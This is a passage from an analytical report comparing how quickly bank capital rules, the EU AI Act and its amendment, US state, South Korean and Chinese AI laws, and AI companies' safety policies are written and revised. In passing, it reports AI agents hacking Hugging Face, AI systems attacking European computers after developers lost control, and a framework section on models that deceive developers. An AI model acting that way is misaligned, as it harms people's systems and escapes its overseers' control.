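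This time requirements would fall. Federal Reserve staff estimate in the *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) that the proposals would cut requirements for the highest-quality capital by 2.4% at the largest banks, or 4.8% together with planned changes to stress tests. Stress tests estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, and the Fed uses them to set part of the bank's capital requirement. The estimates compare the proposals with existing American rules, which are stricter than Basel in places. Staff told the board that the proposal would still be more demanding overall than the international standard.

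The estimated effect went from a 16% increase to a decrease in under three years, which is a very large change for the same international agreement, even though the estimates cover different groups of banks. The delay pushed the decision past an election and a change of leadership at the agencies, and left it to people who wanted a different rule. Whether the change improved the rule depends on how much capital one thinks American banks need. At the March meeting, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson asked how the reductions would affect the chance of bank failures. Staff replied that the chance could rise by an immaterial amount and that capital would stay within the range identified as best in academic studies.

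Bowman asked at the same meeting whether the United States could improve the international standard while adopting it, since some people had suggested adopting it first. Staff answered that countries usually adjust a Basel standard when they adopt it. It would be odd to ignore everything learned in the nine years since 2017, but each adjustment gives the next country a reason to make its own.

The proposals also include a change that the Fed could have made without international negotiation. The Fed charges the largest banks a capital surcharge based partly on their use of short-term wholesale funding, which is large, short-dated borrowing that can disappear in a panic. When it designed the surcharge in 2015, it intended this funding to make up about 20% of the surcharge score. Staff told the board that the actual share had been around 30% from the start. The Fed took eleven years to propose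 a correction. Jefferson asked whether this kind of funding had become more likely to vanish under stress, and staff said they had not studied that in their analysis. The proposal would therefore restore the intended share without establishing that 20% is the right figure now.

Comments closed on 18 June 2026, with large banks pressing for further changes (Reuters, 2026, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*). Bowman testified to Congress again on 1 December and said she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The board scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). That date is nine years and three days after the Committee published the standard.

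The lag continues after a vote because banks still have to build the systems. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out that the March proposal contained no implementation deadline, and that risk departments struggle to get money for projects without one. The proposal would also make banks with $100 billion or more in assets count certain unrealised losses on securities in their capital, phased in over five years. Such losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, but the requirement would not apply in full until the early 2030s.

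### A rule for crypto-assets

Loans and bonds change slowly compared with software. The Committee faced something much closer to the pacing problem that worries AI regulators when it turned to crypto-assets, which are digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a shared ledger called a blockchain.

The Basel Committee published a discussion paper on banks' cryptoasset exposures in December 2019, drafts in June 2021 and June 2022, and a final standard in December 2022. This took three years, about as long as the 2017 package, so the Committee did not move noticeably faster for a fast-moving technology. Before the final standard appeared, the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022 and the exchange FTX went bankrupt that November.

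The standard sorts crypto-assets by how closely they resemble ordinary assets. A tokenised bond gets roughly the same risk weight as the bond itself. Stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, get similar treatment if their reserves and operations pass certain tests. Bitcoin and other unbacked assets fall into a stricter category, with weights of up to 1,250%. At that maximum weight and an 8% capital requirement, a bank that holds $100 of such an asset needs $100 of capital (100 × 1,250% × 8%), so it could lose the whole amount without touching its depositors' money. The standard also caps a bank's total holdings in the stricter category at 2% of its core capital.

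Most stablecoins run on open blockchains, which anyone can help operate. The Committee considered the risks of these networks too hard to control, so stablecoins on them generally fall into the strict category as well. The Committee tightened and clarified the stablecoin tests in July 2024. It also postponed the target date from January 2025 to January 2026.

Meanwhile, the value of stablecoins in circulation more than doubled between the end of 2022 and late 2025, and in July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which licenses stablecoin issuers. In November 2025, weeks before the standard's target date, the Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of it. Its chair, Erik Thedéen, told the *Financial Times* that the growth of stablecoins required a different approach. The EU had included a provisional version of the standard in its 2024 banking law, but neither the United States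 nor the United Kingdom had adopted the standard.

The Committee deliberately made the standard strict by default, so reopening it before it was due to apply was not necessarily a failure. While nobody knew which crypto-assets would last, the Committee told banks to stay mostly out of them. If that was too strict, banks would lose useful business, but the mistake would not cause a banking crisis. The standard still had a gap, because a risk weight on the crypto-assets a bank owns does nothing about the risk from crypto firms that are its depositors. Silvergate and Signature, two American banks with many crypto customers, failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew their money.

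A strict default may also help regulators recognize sooner that a rule needs changing. Banks and stablecoin issuers had a strong incentive to tell the Committee that its rule was too harsh, and they began doing so at once. If the rule had been too lenient, they would have had little reason to complain. One case can't prove this, but it suggests that a regulator unsure about a new technology should expect to hear about overly strict rules much sooner than about lax ones.

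### Did slowness buy wide adoption?

The best defence of the Committee's pace is that consensus takes time but produces rules that countries adopt. Members who feel ignored can refuse to adopt a standard. More than 100 jurisdictions now use some version of the Basel rules, including many with no seat on the Committee, and few international regulators have had their rules adopted as widely.

The dates give this argument only limited support. Basel I spread furthest relative to expectations, since the BIS records that virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually introduced it. Yet the Committee agreed on it just seven months after the first draft. The 2017 package followed several years of study and three more of public deliberation, but only the trading-book review, which took even longer to agree, has been adopted more slowly.

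Basel I was also much simpler than its successors. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England counted 30 pages for Basel I, 347 for Basel II and 616 for Basel III. More pages mean more things to dispute and more systems to rebuild, so wide adoption seems to be due to simplicity rather than patience. If so, a committee could move faster by regulating fewer things, but the rule would be cruder.

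Non-members adopted the Basel rules for their own reasons. Investors and foreign supervisors treat compliance as a sign that a bank is sound, so if a country stays outside the system, its banks may pay more to borrow or have trouble opening branches abroad. Neither this pressure nor peer review, which the Committee introduced in 2012, depends on how long the members spent negotiating. Reviewers compare each member's rules with the standard and publish the differences, and the BIS says many jurisdictions made their rules more consistent during the reviews. But when reviewers found the EU materially non-compliant in 2014, the EU kept its rules.

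Consensus probably matters more inside the Committee, where unusual circumstances have helped members reach it. They agreed on what a banking crisis looks like and had lived through several. Each also feared that its banks would lose business to countries with weaker rules. A group writing international standards for AI would start with less agreement about which disasters it was trying to prevent. It might therefore need longer than the Committee to reach a consensus, or settle for a narrower standard among the few countries where the leading developers are based.

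The dates also don't show whether a faster revision would have been better. Basel III took only a year to agree partly because the Committee left the hardest questions about internal models for the 2017 package, so the fast revision and the slow one were to some extent two parts of the same work. Basel II gives a stronger reason not to count every year of delay as harm. Estimates from US banks suggest that if the United States had applied it on the original schedule, those banks would have entered the 2007–2009 crisis with substantially lower capital requirements. American taxpayers were probably better off because the delay kept an outdated rule in place.

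## How long European AI rules took to write and amend, 2021 to 2026

EU lawmakers took a little over three years to write the AI Act and less than eight months to amend it. The amendment mostly postponed rules that did not yet apply, and a delay is easier to agree on than a new rule.

Different parts of the Act have different timetables. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Makers of "high-risk" AI systems must manage risks, check their training data, document the system and provide for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III covers hiring, education and law enforcement, among others) or because it is a safety component of a product that has its own EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I).

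The next table has the same columns as the Basel table. Here, "agreement" means adoption by Parliament and the Council or, for the code and the standard, publication of the final text.

| Rule | Problem recognised | First proposal | Agreement | Target date | Actual application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned uses | February 2020 | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
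| AI Act: general-purpose models | May 2022 | December 2022 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses | February 2020 | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026, later December 2027 | Not yet |
| AI Act: high-risk products | February 2020 | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2027, later August 2028 | Not yet |
| Code of practice | June 2024 | November 2024 | July 2025 | Text due May 2025 | August 2025 |
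| First harmonised standard | – | May 2023 (request) | October 2026 | April 2025, later August 2025 | Voluntary |
| Digital Omnibus: postponement | 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 | Before August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Digital Omnibus: new bans | 2026 | 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |

The recognition dates are again the least certain. They are February 2020, when the Commission published a white paper on regulating AI, and May 2022, when France, then chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed duties for general-purpose AI.

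| Rule | First proposal to agreement | Agreement to application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned uses | 3 years 2 months | 8 months | 3 years 10 months |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | 1 year 6 months | 1 year 2 months | 2 years 8 months |
| AI Act: high-risk uses | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 6 months | 6 years 8 months |
| AI Act: high-risk products | 3 years 2 months | 4 years 2 months | 7 years 4 months |
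| Code of practice | 8 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| Digital Omnibus: postponement | 8 months | Less than 1 month | 8 months |
| Digital Omnibus: new bans | Less than 8 months | 5 months | Less than 13 months |

The Basel packages took a median of five years, and the fastest took two years and eleven months. The rules for general-purpose models took slightly less time than that. The high-risk rules will take about as long as Basel II did, if the current dates hold.

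One advantage the EU has over the Basel Committee is that its regulations bind companies in every member state directly, without a second round of national rule-making. But member states still have to appoint authorities to enforce the AI Act, and many were late.

The comparison also mixes new rules with revisions. Six of the seven Basel packages changed an existing accord, whereas the AI Act was new. Its closest Basel counterpart is the first accord, which took five years. Only the Digital Omnibus has amended the Act, so any claim about how fast the EU revises AI law rests on a single case.

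### General-purpose models arrived during the negotiations

The Commission's draft of April 2021 assigned duties according to what an AI system was for. This scheme fitted poorly with models that had no single purpose and could write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts. The Council adopted a position covering general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament added its own duties for such models in June 2023. In the final negotiations in late 2023, negotiators added heavier duties for models with systemic risk and the compute threshold that triggers them.

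Slow negotiation helped here because lawmakers could fairly easily add a chapter on the most important kind of AI while the bill was still open. If the EU had adopted the 2021 draft within a year, the law would have lacked that chapter and needed amending almost at once.

They lost that option when the Act was adopted. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. If Herbosch is right, the AI Office can ask companies to report such incidents voluntarily, but extending the duty would take another amendment.

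### The code of practice

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is short and broad, so the Act left the detail to a code of practice. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the code was due on 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself.

Drafting of the general-purpose AI code of practice started on 30 September 2024 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). They published drafts in November, December and March, missed the May deadline and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in it (EPRS, 2025). The Commission and the AI Board approved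 the code on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

Ten weeks is a short delay by Basel standards, but it left companies about three weeks to read the final text. The AI Office eased the time pressure by promising to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Office also could not enforce the duties until August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

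The drafters spent some of their time bargaining with the companies that the code covers. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, as saying that model providers had won "important concessions" and therefore had no excuse not to follow the code. Companies have this leverage because the code is voluntary, and a version they refuse to sign is of little use.

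Most leading Western developers signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta publicly refused, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. An early version of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's web page on the code, listed 28 full signatories. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, with eight names removed and one added. None of the eight was a leading developer, so the shorter list covers practically the same models.

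The code is due for review every two years, with the first review due by the summer of 2027. New technology, a change in the risks or experience with the Act could prompt an earlier update, and the European Commission has allowed for a streamlined procedure. No revision had appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's page still offered the July 2025 text in September, and the Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not list a revision among the topics of the 18 November meeting.

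The AI Office has instead worked on how companies should interpret the existing text. In February 2026 it set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, as the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported. The fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt partly with "marginal-risk" clauses, which a company can write into its safety policy so that it may exceed its usual limits if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. It also explained how data on how people use a released model can help a company assess systemic risk, and reviewed what companies must disclose about the web crawlers that collect their training data.

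The position on marginal risk matters because a permissive reading would let every developer loosen its safeguards whenever a rival did. The AI Office could state its view at a meeting, without drafts or a consultation. But a company can disagree with that view without breaking any rule, and companies outside the taskforce may never hear the details.

Written interpretation has taken longer. The code's Commitment 8 requires companies to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this requirement and provides a checklist for dividing four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It came out on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code.

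It is debatable whether the code should have changed by now. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that systemic risk shifted dramatically in 2026, as the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, became dangerously good at cyberattacks and AI systems attacked European computers after developers lost control of them. Yet they ask the EU to enforce the existing Act and code fully, and to check companies' claims about compute and test results for itself. They seem to consider weak verification a bigger problem than outdated wording.

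The code also leaves some of the updating to the companies. Each signatory with a systemic-risk model has to keep a safety framework in line with the state of the art and reassess it at least once a year, so its safeguards can change without amending the code. This resembles banks' use of internal models and is open to the same kind of gaming.

Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into practice, and give it general validity across the EU. Parliament and the Council deleted this power in the Digital Omnibus on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. A revised code therefore has fewer formal steps to go through, but there is also no way to extend it to companies that refuse to sign.

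### Standards that missed their deadlines

The high-risk rules depend on harmonised standards, just as the general-purpose rules depend on the code. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and a standard would set out how to test that. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards, and national standards bodies then comment and vote. The presumption of compliance starts only once the Commission publishes the reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

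The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed. According to the European Parliament, the first standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. It took three years and five months from the request, longer than the Act took from proposal to adoption.

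This was partly because the Commission asked for the standards 13 months before the Act was final. It wanted to save time by having the standards and the law written in parallel, but the committee had to write detailed instructions for duties that lawmakers were still changing. After the Act was adopted, the committee had less than eleven months until the first deadline. The consensus procedure also caused delays. The draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, a year before publication. That month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage went well.

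AI standards are also hard to write because engineers have much less experience testing whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly than testing whether a lift will hold its load. Even with faster voting, a committee cannot standardise a test method until researchers have settled on one.

Guidance was also late, even though the Commission can issue it without anyone else's consent. The Commission missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The number of parties who must agree therefore predicts speed poorly when one small staff has to produce guidelines, templates and codes at the same time.

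### The Digital Omnibus

By late 2025 the high-risk rules were less than a year away and companies had no standards to follow. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the text on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A parliamentary briefing gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the official text contradicts this. The regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

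Parliament and the Council delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Companies that already had AI image, audio, video or text generators on the market got an extra four months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the output.

The Commission had originally proposed that the duties for high-risk uses start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and those for products twelve months after. The latest possible start dates would have been December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Parliament and the Council kept these dates but removed the link to the Commission's confirmation. Companies now know when the duties will start, but the duties will not start early if the standards are ready early.

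The postponement will also have an effect after it ends, because it adds 16 months' worth of high-risk systems to those exempt from most of the rules. A system on the market before the rules apply stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the company can keep selling new units of the same model. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change, because companies update most software often. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

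The regulation also made some rules stricter. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably be made to produce such material without major technical changes, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

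The safeguards have to match the state of the art, so providers will have to improve them as methods of getting around them improve, even if the law is not amended again. The drawback is that a provider cannot be sure today which safeguards a regulator will consider adequate next year.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that these bans were not in the Commission's proposal and that Parliament introduced them during the negotiations. They went from proposal to application in under 13 months, faster than any Basel package, partly because hardly anyone was willing to defend such systems and partly because the bans were in a bill that had to pass before August. A proposal to rewrite the duties on systemic risk would have neither advantage.

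EU lawmakers took much longer to recognize the need for the bans than to decide on them. Parliament and the Council justified the bans by citing developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of "nudification" apps. But DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women, appeared in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. A 2024 directive on violence against women deals with people who share such images, but lawmakers took about seven years from DeepNude's appearance to act against the systems that make them.

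### Quick amendment or late preparation

The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, attribute the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities. According to the recitals, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much and made the rules less effective. The recitals also state that experience with the parts already in force should inform the rest.

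The delay in producing one required template is good evidence that the EU was not ready for the Act's original timetable. The Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it, and requires the AI Office to give them a template. The Commission did not publish a draft for comment until November 2026, more than three months after the duty to assess would have applied under the original timetable. Enforcing the duty on time would have meant either punishing organisations for the Commission's delay or letting them comply in name only.

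Critics saw the Omnibus as deregulation more than repair. In November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called the wider package, which also covered data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible. They also wanted to keep strict limits on using sensitive personal data to look for bias, and the duty to register systems that a company has decided are not high-risk despite what they are used for. Parliament and the Council restored the strict limits and kept the registration duty but required fewer details, so the criticism had some effect on the text.

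The critics have a point that companies asked for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman publicly ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed a postponement of up to 16 months. Late standards are a real reason for a delay, but companies help write them. If a missing standard reliably postpones the law, companies that dislike the law have less reason to hurry, which is a bad incentive even if none of them stalled on purpose.

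The revision lag was about 15 months, counted from April 2025, when the committee missed its first deadline and the August 2026 date was already in serious doubt. The Commission was slow to respond, taking almost seven months to accept this and propose a change. Parliament and the Council adopted the change in less than eight months, which was fast for a bill that 27 governments and an elected parliament had to agree on. It entered into force 19 days after adoption.

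Even so, the Omnibus is weak evidence that the EU can update its AI rules as quickly as the technology changes. Its main change gave everyone more time to prepare for rules drafted in 2021, without any check on whether those rules still fit. Postponement is also the only kind of revision that bank regulators have made quickly, as they did repeatedly with the final Basel III package. Delaying a rule doesn't require agreement on a better one, and the firms affected rarely object.

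The new timetable leaves little time to spare. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the AI Act fits together with product-safety laws. It has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for high-risk uses begin, to publish a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Most of the standards are not ready yet. If they are still not ready by the summer of 2027, lawmakers will have to apply the rules without them or postpone again. A second Omnibus that moved as fast as the first would need to be proposed by about April 2027.

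## AI rules outside the EU and companies' own safety policies

President Biden issued the first broad federal rules on AI in the United States in October 2023 as an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

Biden's order required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It also covered very large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the threshold for these as 10²⁰ operations per second, combined with fast networking. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

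The order was easy to update in principle, since the Commerce Department could replace these figures without going back to the president, but the department never did so. In September 2024 it proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump took office. Ansari argues that the order at least proved such reporting to be administratively workable. That seems generous, because the regular reports never began and, as Ansari concedes, the accuracy of the companies' figures was never tested.

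### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise whether to change the definitions that determine who the law covers. Only the legislature can act on this advice. If the department recommends a new threshold on the first deadline and lawmakers pass it in the 2027 session, it would normally take effect in January 2028. A year is quick for a legislature, and the change would take longer if lawmakers did not agree at the first attempt.

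An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change the bill's compute threshold by regulation. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that rules for such a young technology have to be adaptable. The law he signed a year later is less adaptable in this respect, though it also demands much less of developers.

New York has already amended its AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators promised to amend it. The March 2026 amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and deleted a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also created an AI office with power to write rules inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor. This gives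 New York a faster way to change some of the law's duties than California has.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state laws, would end this experimentation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November Republicans were looking for another bill that could include pre-emption, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

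Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a milder version in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The time limit works like a sunset clause, so Congress would have to revisit the question, but until then any correction to the rules on model development would have to come from Congress.

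In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the most Congress might pass before the November elections was a weak measure on electricity costs. The White House turned instead to a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Many members of the incoming Congress want stricter rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

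### South Korea and China

South Korea set its compute threshold at a lower level of law than California did. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into a single AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, leaving about 13 months to prepare. The Act imposes safety duties for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A presidential decree sets that amount, and it needs the cabinet's approval but not the Assembly's. The science ministry published a draft decree for comment in November 2025. The decree took effect with the Act about ten weeks later, on 22 January 2026, and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

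Ten weeks is much less time than a new statute takes, but this was a first decree with a fixed deadline. An amendment would have no deadline, and the ministry would first have to notice that the 10²⁶ figure was no longer suitable. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so it will have little enforcement experience to learn from before 2027.

China has regulated one kind of AI at a time. Its measure on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by one on synthetic media in January 2023 and one on generative AI in August 2023. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) includes all three in its review of more than 40 documents. When chatbots arrived, the Cyberspace Administration of China could write a new measure for them without revising the older ones.

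The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of its generative AI measures in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version took effect four months later, without needing a parliamentary vote, and was looser than the draft. The draft made companies responsible for ensuring that generated content was true and accurate, which no developer could have promised. Under the final version, companies had to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and systems not offered to the public were exempt.

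The precise numbers are in technical documents that supplement the measures. Under a February 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, companies were to discard any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or harmful. Their models were also to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should not answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025. Officials can therefore tighten a test without amending the measures, which were still called "interim" more than two years after they took effect.

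China's record is the best evidence that a government can write AI rules within months. But the same few agencies draft, interpret and enforce the rules, which are in large part meant to control political speech. A government that has to answer to courts and an opposition could more easily copy China's narrow measures and separate technical documents than its speed.

### Company safety policies

AI developers can change their own safety policies without asking anyone outside the company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first major one in September 2023. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The company must publish each new version, with a list of changes,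 by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to consult the public.

| Version | Effective | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | – |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; longer testing interval; less detailed safeguards | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Mostly tighter |
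| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Unilateral pause dropped; regular risk reports and a public roadmap added | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Research threshold clarified | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons redefined | Unclear |
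| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised; fewer staff see full risk reports; redactions must be disclosed | Mixed |

That is eight revisions in under three years, four of them within 20 weeks of version 3.0. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026.

Some revisions fitted the policy to what the company was already doing. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that frequent deadlines produced rushed tests. That may be true, but models were improving quickly at the time. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied it to a model, Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing the model.

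The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of such progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

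Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy left it unclear whether researchers' output or AI progress itself had to double to reach the threshold. Version 3.1 specified AI progress, which is harder to double because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI did much of the work but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. Both choices have a rationale, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but they also made it harder to reach.

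Anthropic nevertheless announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, which based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, the research group METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise it, even though it can observe its own models every day.

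OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their policies less often. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it 16 months later, in April 2025. The new version reduced four risk levels to two, added AI self-improvement as a category and stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels and a section on models that deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped a closely related risk. Both companies could revise quickly, but they made opposite changes on this type of risk, so at least one probably made its policy worse.

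A company's policy can also gain legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's rules can therefore change as quickly as companies revise their frameworks, much as a bank's capital requirement changes with its internal model. Not every company promise becomes enforceable, however. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate document, so it can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the framework that California enforces.

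### The dropped promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic ended that promise with Version 3.0 in February 2026.

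Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that stopped loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company therefore separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. British bank supervisors reasoned similarly when they postponed Basel III to wait for the United States.

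Anthropic still promises to delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, or "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its models are safe. The old policy required Anthropic to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate, whereas the new one lets it continue unless it has such evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack.

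The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it does not fully explain the timing. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Earlier versions of its policy also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added similar language about competitors in their 2025 revisions. In 2026, Anthropic gave up the presumption that it would stop first and have to justify any exception.

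Anthropic drew fresh criticism in November 2026, shortly before its planned stock-market listing. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a statement in which leading figures condemned the company for a "reckless race" towards AI that can improve itself. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, was among the critics. Anthropic's old promise would have allowed such a race but required the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

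On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not cover development. In the essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation that would limit the speed of self-improvement for every developer.

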